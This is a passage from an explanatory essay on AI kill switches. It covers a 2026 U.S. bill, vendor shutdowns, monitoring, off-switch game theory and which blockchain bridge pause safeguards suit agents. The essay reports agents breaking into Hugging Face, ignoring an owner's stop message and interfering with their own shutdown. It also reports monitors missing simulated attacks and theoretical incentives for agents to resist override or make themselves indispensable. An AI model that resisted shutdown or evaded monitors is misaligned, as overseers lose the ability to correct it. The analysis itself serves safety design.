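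Suppose the firm uses a second agent to check invoices for fraud, and a forged invoice contains such a signal. The check never finishes, so the result depends on the firm's payment rule. If the firm pays every invoice that the checker hasn't rejected, it pays the forgery. If it pays only approved invoices, the forgery stays unpaid, but the honest invoices queued behind it may stay unpaid too. The second rule is better, especially if ordinary software sets the forged invoice aside for a person to review and restarts the checker on the next one.

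Filtering the stop signal out of incoming documents would help, but a filter can miss things. A channel that outsiders can't write to, such as a stop button that bypasses the model, is safer. Olejnik is warning about a design weakness, and no known theft has depended on it. Summer Yue had the reverse problem with OpenClaw, where the agent's rightful owner typed a stop message and the agent carried on.

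### What the AI Kill Switch Act would authorise

American lawmakers have been more worried about companies that can't stop their own systems. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an agent running on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Two days later, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill to require kill switches.

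The U.S. Congress's *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would cover AI systems developed using more than $100 million worth of computing power at market prices. It would apply to companies that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Those companies would have to be able to stop the model from producing output, suspend particular users, cut off all users and shut the system down.

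The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of CISA, could order any of these steps after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. The response must be proportionate. The bill lists four kinds of incident, all of them outside structured testing:

- someone or something sabotages a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- the system behaves in an unintended way that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage;
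- the system hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- the system escapes control, for example by pursuing a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend.

The last two don't require any harm, so the government could act early. A company that defies an order could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day, after notice and a hearing. It would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the Secretary would then have five days to answer. The order would stay in force during that time, and the request would count as refused if the Secretary didn't answer. A company that received a mistaken order could therefore wait a week and get no answer. It could also challenge the order in a federal appeals court within 60 days. The bill sets no expiration date for orders.

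The bill addresses failed halts much more than false ones. A company must report interference with a genuine shutdown order within 15 days as a covered incident, but it doesn't have to report that someone shut down a healthy system with a forged order or a stolen administrator login, unless that fits another category of covered incident. The bill also doesn't require companies to secure the switch, and it doesn't explain how they should check that an order comes from the government. With $20 million a day at stake, a company might be reluctant to spend long checking.

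CISA could fill some of these gaps when it writes the detailed rules, and its advice after the Stryker attack would be a sensible start. The bill gives CISA 90 days to write the binding rules but 180 days for its voluntary standards on shutting a system down, so companies might have to build the switch before seeing those standards.

The revenue test could leave another gap. If regulators treat each model as a separate technology, a model released in March 2027 would have earned nothing in 2026 and so would fall outside the law until 2028 at the earliest. Regulators could avoid this by counting successive models as one system, and the bill also lets the Secretary revise the definitions every year.

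Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill, H.R. 9917, was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November. Lieu, the newly elected House Democratic caucus chair, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended.

### The case for requiring a switch

The sponsors mainly argue that having no halt is also dangerous. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu says in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) that American law doesn't currently require developers of the most powerful models to be able to intervene when a system behaves dangerously. The office also cites an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86% of voters supported such a requirement. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, one of the groups backing the bill, argues that developers who can stop their agents will be able to sell them for riskier work.

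The Hugging Face break-in supports the general argument better than it supports this bill. Lieu's office presents the bill as a response to the break-in, but Broadband Breakfast points out that it began inside a structured test and involved a model that OpenAI hadn't released. The bill excludes incidents in testing and covers only systems that a company offers to others. One could argue that a test stops being "in a controlled environment", as the bill's definition requires, once the agent leaves that environment. It is harder to argue that the bill covers an unreleased model.

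The Washington Examiner opinion piece *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) opposes the bill and attributes it to science fiction. That objection is weak because OpenAI had disclosed a real break-in eight days earlier. The stronger objections concern the harm a working switch can do.

### When a vendor goes offline

Many companies' agents depend on a model that another company runs. The research firm Gartner warned in its *First Take* on the bill that an agent tied directly to one vendor's model would fail as soon as the government ordered the vendor to withdraw that model. Slower service or the loss of a single feature could also stop a business process. Gartner recommends connecting the agent to the vendor through software that can switch to another model.

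Customers had already experienced a similar shutdown. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to bar the AI company Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its new models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic saw no choice but to disable both models for everyone, apologised to customers and called the order a misunderstanding. Its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

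CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* stresses that the government hadn't ordered a general shutdown. Anthropic disabled the models for every customer because it judged that this was the only way to comply. Lieu's office cites the episode as a reason to give the government a clear shutdown power instead of making it stretch an export law. A company that can suspend particular accounts, as the bill requires, might also have less need to switch off a model for everyone. That wouldn't necessarily have helped here, since an account doesn't usually show its user's nationality.

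A firm whose invoice agent used Fable 5 could have switched to Opus 4.8 if its software allowed it, which supports Gartner's advice. But automatic switching can defeat the firm's own kill switch. If the firm blocks a misbehaving agent's access to one model and the backup software treats the block as an outage, the software will keep the agent running on another model. Before switching models, the software therefore has to check whether the firm has halted the agent. The replacement model may also read invoices differently, so the firm should test it beforehand with payments switched off.

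TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs* advises companies negotiating contracts to consider a vendor's power to intervene, even before any law requires it. For a small firm, the most useful terms would be prompt notice of a halt and a record of the last actions its agent completed.

British MPs have proposed amending a cybersecurity bill to allow regulations letting a minister order whole data centres to shut down in an AI emergency, according to A-Team Insight's *Why an AI ‘Kill Switch’ Is Harder Than It Sounds*. The government hadn't endorsed the amendment at the time of the article. Such an order could also stop hospitals' or banks' software running in the same building as the dangerous system.

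### Nvidia's objection to switches in chips

Some proposals would build the halt into the hardware. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research group, proposed AI chips that work only with a valid licence. An authority could then stop an AI system by withholding licences from the chips it runs on. According to Axios, the group acknowledged that existing versions of this technology would need hardening against determined attempts to bypass it.

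Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, rejected the idea of remote switches in an August 2025 statement. MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) reports that David Reber Jr., the company's chief security officer, wrote the statement after Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over suspicions that its chips already contained such controls. Nvidia therefore had a commercial reason to reject such switches as firmly as possible.

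In NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, Reber called kill switches built into chips "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". The same kinds of chip run medical scanners, air-traffic radar systems and self-driving cars, so anyone who took control of the switch could stop much more than AI agents. The owner couldn't remove a flaw in the hardware. Reber's example is the Clipper Chip of 1993, an encryption chip with a backdoor for the American government. Researchers soon found fundamental flaws in it.

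Reber distinguished these switches from the remote-wipe feature on phones, which is optional software under the user's control. Seven months later, an intruder used a remote-wipe feature against Stryker. The owner's consent makes a remote control more legitimate, and the owner can change or remove the control after an attack, but neither prevents an intruder from using it first.

Nvidia's objection applies much less to the AI Kill Switch Act, which doesn't require anything in chips. A company that runs a model on its own servers can generally refuse requests to it already, so a duty to maintain and test that ability gives an attacker little new to steal. The government's power to give orders adds somewhat more risk, because someone might forge an order or mislead the officials who issue one. Licences in chips would add the most, because a thief who controlled the licensing system could stop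 every chip that depended on it, or keep chips running that the authorities wanted to stop. The reply that having no halt is dangerous is therefore convincing for a switch at the company that runs the model, but considerably less so for one in every chip.

### Automatic shutdown or a person's approval

The owner of a kill switch has to decide whether software may trigger it without human approval. Automatic shutdown avoids the delay while a person reads an alert and decides, but it also lets anyone who can deceive the detector stop the agent.

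A simple comparison shows when automation is worthwhile. Let p be the share of alarms that are genuine, D the loss during the time a person would take to confirm a genuine one, and F the cost of a halt after a false one. If the person always decides correctly, automatic shutdown is cheaper when

pD > (1 − p)F

Suppose 5% of the invoice agent's alarms are genuine, the agent can lose $1,000 while someone checks, and an unnecessary halt costs $20 in late payments. Halting automatically saves an average of $50 per alarm and costs $19, so it is worthwhile. For a shop that loses $2,000 in orders whenever its agent stops, the cost would be $1,900 per alarm, and the shop should wait for a person to check the alarm before halting.

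An attacker can change these numbers. If someone causes nine extra false alarms for every ordinary one, only 0.5% of the invoice agent's alarms are genuine. Automation then saves $5 per alarm and costs $19.90. The attacker can also time the false alarms for when a halt does the most damage, which raises F. After a week of pointless halts, the firm may switch the detector off, which could be what the attacker wanted.

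TechTarget's *Why businesses need an AI agent kill switch* recommends immediate hard stops for the most serious faults, where preventing further damage matters more than avoiding disruption. It distinguishes these from circuit breakers, which may stop only the malfunctioning part of an agent. The invoice firm could let the detector automatically block new payments while the agent continues to sort invoices. A person would then decide whether to end the whole process. If nobody answered, payments could stay blocked until morning with little harm.

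OpenAI currently relies on people to confirm many alerts, but Axios reports that the company aims for "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in. If so, a person would have had enough time to stop the agents, and better detection would have helped more than automatic shutdown. But a monitor is easier to design for a known incident than for the next one.

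Neither method works if no alarm sounds. Anthropic's risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, describes monitoring that the company tested with 40 simulated attacks of its own design, running each one ten times. Axios reports that the monitoring caught only eight of the attacks in all ten runs and 20 in none. The other 12 must have been caught in one to nine runs each, which puts the overall detection rate between 23% and 47%. Researchers from the nonprofit METR then spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system and found several previously unknown weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has fixed.

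These attacks were deliberately difficult, so the monitoring would probably catch a larger share of ordinary misbehaviour. But requiring a person's approval doesn't help with missed attacks, because the person never hears of them. It helps only with false alarms, and only if the person can check something other than the detector's report. At the invoice firm, the person could check the payment service's record before deciding whether the agent has really paid a stranger.

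## Which lessons carry over from bridges to agents

A bridge is unusually easy to stop. Its money leaves through one contract, anyone can count the loss, and a pause keeps the rest in place. An AI agent may have none of these advantages, so a safeguard that works on a bridge may not work on an agent.

Few published works compare bridges and agents directly. Chainscore Labs, a blockchain consultancy, equates an agent's kill switch with a circuit breaker. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) borrows from financial markets instead and proposes circuit breakers for whole economies of interacting agents. These would trip on signs such as a sudden rise in transactions between agents. The response could range from higher fees for a few agents to a pause of all non-essential activity.

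### Five conditions for the comparison

| Condition | Bridge | Agent with one capped payment account | Agent with general tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| All harm passes through one exit | Usually, the contract that releases tokens | Yes, the payment service | No |
| Harm comes in a countable unit | Yes, tokens | Yes, money | Rarely |
| The halt is reversible | Usually | Usually, apart from late fees | Depends on the task |
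| The public can see who halted what | Usually, on the blockchain | No, the logs are private | No, and several companies may hold parts of the log |
| The system doesn't react to the halt | Yes | Uncertain, but it can do little | Uncertain |

The agent with one payment account is similar to the bridge. If the payment service enforces a limit of $1,000 in any hour, the firm knows in advance the most it can lose in an hour, however badly the agent behaves. Whether the agent reacts to a halt also matters less because, as Perez points out in *The Law of Stop* (2026), a firm can close an account or revoke a credential whatever the model writes.

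The comparison gets much weaker if the agent holds the private key to its own blockchain wallet. No payment service can then block the agent, and it can publish smart contracts as well as pay. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (2025) warns that nobody can remove a harmful smart contract from the blockchain once an agent has put it there. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, lists how to control such agents while they are running as an open research question. Giving the agent an allowance from a wallet that someone else controls avoids much of the problem.

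Agent halts are harder to learn from because they mostly leave traces in private logs. When a committee uses Lido's CircuitBreaker, the blockchain publicly records the committee, the contract and the length of the pause. Perez had two language models classify about 1,400 entries in the AI Incident Database, kept 1,213 of them, and found no stop in roughly 80% of those. Where someone could have stopped an agentic system but didn't, the missing element was mostly technical. For harms such as fraud and deepfakes, it was mostly the legal authority to act. The 80% figure is a poor measure of how often halts work, because an agent that someone stops in time may never cause an incident worth reporting.

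### Harm without a unit

A cap works on a bridge because each stolen ether does the same harm, whereas an agent's actions vary widely in the harm they do. An agent limited to deleting 100 files a day can still delete the only copy of the firm's accounts. One email can disclose the whole customer list, and taking down confidential code that an agent has published doesn't remove the copies other people have made. The loss formula for bridges requires the value at risk and the amount that can leave at once, and nobody can supply either figure for an agent with general tools.

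Limiting the number of actions still helps when the damage comes from repetition. Summer Yue's email agent deleted more than 200 messages, and a limit of 20 deletions an hour would probably have saved most of them. Important messages could still have been among those deleted.

To prevent a single harmful action, the firm has to intervene before the action takes effect. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites research in which software held an agent's external actions in a buffer and checked them before carrying them out, which reduced irreversible mistakes. Similarly, if an outbox held each email for ten minutes, a halt during that time could stop the email from being sent. Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don’t Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* argues for treating shutdown as a system rather than an event, with filters and limits that act before anyone needs the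 switch and a way to repair the agent's state afterwards.

### A task stopped halfway

Suppose a shop asks an agent to move 10,000 customer records to a new system. For each customer, the agent takes the four steps below. Once it has moved all the records, it switches the shop's website to the new system. The types of action come from *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026).

| Step | Type of action | What the shop can do after a halt |
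|---|---|---|
| Read the old record | Changes nothing | No repair needed |
| Copy it to the new system | Reversible | Delete the copy |
| Email the customer about the move | Compensable | Send a correction |
| Delete the old record | Irreversible without a backup | Nothing |

After the agent has moved 6,000 customers' records, an employee notices that it is garbling addresses and stops it. The website still uses the old system, which now holds only 4,000 records, so 6,000 customers can't log in. They could log in before the task began and could have done so again if the agent had finished. The halt was still right because it kept the other 4,000 addresses from being garbled, but it also caused an outage.

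The shop could have avoided this by changing the order of the steps. If the agent copies everything first, then switches the website, and deletes the old records a week later, a halt during the copying leaves the website working and the old records intact. Zhai and colleagues recommend postponing irreversible steps like this. They also propose a "reversibility ratio", the share of a task's tools that change nothing or whose effects the agent can exactly undo. If the website switch counts as reversible, three of the five tools here qualify, so the ratio is 60%. But the ratio is a poor guide to danger, because the one tool that deletes records can do more harm than the other four together.

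Researchers are also building ways to undo an agent's work. *POLAR* (2026) traces many of them to the saga pattern, a database technique from 1987. Each step has a compensating action, and the software runs these in reverse order if the task fails. *Planarian* (2026) describes a system that takes snapshots of the agent's local files and records compensating actions for changes on remote services. That system could delete the shop's copied records but couldn't unsend the emails.

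Such tools seem to be rare. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found a rollback mechanism in 27 of 435 works, about 6%. Deleting the failed steps from the agent's conversation doesn't undo them, and it may not remove their influence on the model. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports an audit in which data left on the model's server changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases, even though the new request no longer contained the discarded text.

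After repairing the damage, the shop might not have to start over. Zhai and colleagues tested an algorithm that goes back only to the earliest step that conflicts with the user's new instructions. In 1,008 runs on simulated tasks, it did about as well as a full restart and discarded about one fifteenth as many completed steps.

Perez compares this kind of halt to shutting down a chemical plant, where cutting the power can release pressure and heat that the running process contains. Plant operators therefore shut down in a set sequence. An agent with general tools similarly needs a fast halt that blocks its outside actions and a slower procedure that leaves its work in a consistent state.

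### The off-switch game

Unlike a bridge contract, an agent pursuing a goal may have a reason to avoid being paused, because it can't reach the goal while it is switched off. This reason doesn't depend on emotions or a wish to survive. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies when such an agent would still have a reason to leave its off switch enabled.

In the game, a robot can act at once and bypass the off switch, propose the action and wait, or switch itself off. If it waits, a human either allows the action or switches the robot off. The robot wants whatever is best for the human but is unsure what that is.

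Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, retells an example by Stuart Russell, one of the inventors of the off-switch game. A robot called Rob can book an expensive hotel for Alice. The booking's value to her is uncertain, and Rob treats every value from −40 to 60 as equally likely.

| Rob's choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Book without asking | 10 |
| Switch off | 0 |
| Ask Alice and accept her answer | 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 0 = 18 |

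There is a 60% chance that Alice wants the hotel, and if she does, booking it is worth 30 on average. Otherwise she refuses and loses nothing. Asking is best because she can refuse a bad booking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot never does worse by waiting for the human's decision if the human always chooses correctly. It does strictly better if it thinks the action could be either good or bad.

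The result depends on the human's judgement as well as the robot's uncertainty. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, derive an exact threshold for a robot whose belief about the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The robot waits for the human if

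|μ| ≤ σ² / 2β

where β measures how error-prone the human is. Suppose the robot expects the action to be worth 30, with a standard deviation of 20. If β is 5, the human wrongly blocks an action worth 10 about 12% of the time. The threshold is then 40, so the robot waits. If β is 10, the human makes that mistake 27% of the time, the threshold falls to 20, and the robot acts without asking. A designer could make the robot less sure of itself, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that too much uncertainty makes it less useful.

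### Objections to the game

Neth objects that even a small chance of a misleading answer can stop a confident robot from deferring. If Rob thinks the hotel is worth between −10 and 90 to Alice, booking at once is worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5, so Rob does better by not asking if her answer is wrong more than about 1.2% of the time. In the earlier example, the error rate would have to exceed about 31% because Rob had much more to learn from her.

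A stolen off switch also sends the agent misleading signals. In Neth's example, Rob would have reason to bypass the switch if thieves would block a good booking more than about 1.2% of the time. At least in this model, protecting a halt from thieves therefore also gives an agent more reason to accept it.

Agents can also obey too readily. Perez describes one that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator rights because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's. It is safer for the software that carries out a halt, rather than the agent, to check who ordered it.

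Another objection is that the person and the agent may know different things. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a person wants to delete some files and an assistant has code for the job. The person knows which version of the operating system the computer runs, and the assistant knows which version the code suits. The average result is at best 1 if the assistant always waits for permission, but 1.75 if it runs code for the old version without asking and asks only about code for the new one. The assistant therefore has a reason to bypass even a perfectly rational person. An invoice agent that has read thousands of documents its owner hasn't seen could be in a similar position. Telling the owner more might not solve the problem, since Garber and colleagues find cases where the assistant defers less when the human is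 better informed.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) shows that a robot may ignore a shutdown command if it starts with a mistaken model of what people value. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that uncertainty is necessary for deference when the human is not fully rational, and warns against building systems that don't account for uncertainty.

Other work starts from agents that are sure of their goals. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) proves that agents meeting some innocuous-seeming conditions will often try to prevent their shutdown button from being pressed, or to cause it to be pressed. In principle, then, an agent could bring about a false halt as well as a failed one. In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) argues that an agent with a settled goal gains from anything that makes an override less likely, and that this need not involve harming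 anyone. The agent could instead become indispensable. For example, a firm that can no longer pay its suppliers without the agent will hesitate to stop it.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, replies that arguments of this kind need further assumptions about what agents value. An agent may care about human preferences as well as its task, and may want to continue only until someone asks it to stop. Thorstad compares such an agent to a dog that wants to eat something unpleasant but drops it when told to. In recent tests, some models interfered with their own shutdown while trying to finish a task, though Thorstad notes that clearer instructions eliminated this in a follow-up study of three models.

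Neth cautions that nothing in the design of current language models obviously corresponds to the decision rules in these games. The games are therefore more useful for showing where an incentive could arise than for predicting what a particular agent will do. That uncertainty is a good reason to follow Perez's advice and base a halt on controls the agent can't change or get around.

### Which bridge safeguards transfer

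A judgement marked "inference" in this table follows from how the two kinds of system work, without a published study behind it.

| Safeguard | Agent with one payment account | Agent with general tools | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause-only role | Transfers | Transfers, but a halt can do more damage | Inference |
| Separate resume authority | Transfers | Transfers, with a check of unfinished work | Published work and inference |
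| Narrow scope | Transfers | Needs change | Published work and inference |
| Single use | Fails | Fails | Inference |
| Heartbeat | Needs change | Needs change | Inference |
| Read-back | Needs change | Needs change | Published work and inference |
| Deposit | Fails | Fails | Inference |
| Expiry | Mostly fails | Fails | Inference |

A login that can only stop an agent limits what a thief can do with it, much as a pause-only key does on a bridge. But when the agent has general tools, the thief can stop it at a damaging moment, such as halfway through a shop's move to a new system. The login should therefore be able only to block the agent's outside actions, not to delete its work or logs.

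Separating the power to resume from the power to halt matters even more for an agent than for a bridge, because the agent may carry on from a bad state. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tested six models on web tasks that users interrupted with new instructions, and found that even capable agents often continued with outdated assumptions. Whoever restarts an agent should first find out what it left unfinished. Perez examined 40 legal and policy documents on AI and found that only seven contained binding requirements for being able to stop a system, and that none fully explained when it could resume. Anthropic's return of Fable 5 is a better guide than these documents. The company first trained a filter against the bypass that had prompted the government's order, then restored access in stages.

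A bridge can limit a halt to one token, and a firm can just as easily block one payment account. Perez warns that with general tools, halting an activity in one place may leave it running elsewhere. Agrawal and colleagues add that agents that would each wait for approval on their own may not do so as a group. They prove that individual deference carries over to the group when the value of the agents' joint actions is the sum of the separate values, but otherwise it may not. It therefore seems better to limit the halt by type of action than by agent. The shop could block deletions and outgoing emails for every agent working on the move while letting them keep reading records.

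Single-use pause authority suits Lido because its committees rarely need to pause anything and token holders can reappoint them by vote. A firm may have to stop its agents several times a week. If each halt used up the operator's authority, one false alarm would leave the firm unable to stop them, and an agent that benefited would have a reason to cause one. An hourly limit on each operator's halts avoids this problem.

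For agents, the heartbeat works better in reverse. A Lido committee that stops sending heartbeats loses its power to pause, and the contracts keep running. A firm's monitoring system could instead send the heartbeat, and the agent would lose access to its tools when the signal stopped. A thief or power cut that disabled the monitor would then cause a false halt instead of a failed one. That is usually the better error for an agent that pays invoices, but an agent doing a task like the shop's move should first reach a safe stopping point if it can do so without sending or deleting anything more. The firm should also keep the heartbeat's original purpose by regularly checking that its operators can still log in.

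Lido's read-back is harder to copy for agents. CircuitBreaker can use a single transaction to trigger a pause, check that it worked and cancel everything if it didn't. An agent's halt may involve several companies, and no single transaction covers them all. The firm can still check the result from outside, which is necessary because asking the agent whether it has stopped would prove very little. For example, the firm can confirm that the payment service refuses a one-cent test payment from the agent's account.

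The halt also has to cover output from work already under way. *Serving a Revisable World* (Zhang, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a model server that gives each version of a task the authority to publish output, and withdraws that authority as soon as a new version replaces it. In replays of recorded interruptions of coding agents, the server let no outdated output through. A firm could use this method for halts, but the method wouldn't recall a request that had already reached an outside service.

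Snowbridge's proposed deposit is meant to discourage strangers from halting a public bridge for no reason. A firm knows which employees can stop its agents and can discipline anyone who misuses that power, so making employees risk their own money would mainly discourage necessary halts. People can be slow to intervene even when they risk nothing. Perez describes a man who was caught in an escalator at a station near Boston in February 2026. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the stop button, and he later died. Agents could also physically hurt people. In one of Perez's scenarios, an agent lets a connected oven overheat while only a child is at home. For such agents, letting anyone press the stop button and penalizing misuse afterwards makes more sense than requiring a deposit.

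An expiry date on a halt keeps bridge users' money from being frozen forever. A halted invoice agent usually holds nobody else's money, and an employee can pay the suppliers in the meantime. A timer would restart the agent before anyone had checked it, perhaps in the middle of a task. The timer could instead alert a manager or hand the work to a person.

Expiry makes more sense for a government's order to stop an AI service, because many customers may depend on the service and the company can't lift the order itself. Perez cites the American Clean Air Act as a precedent. It lets the environmental regulator issue an emergency order lasting up to 60 days when going to court is impracticable. The AI Kill Switch Act has no such limit. Adding one would make the government justify a longer halt, and the company could still keep the model off if it hadn't fixed the problem.
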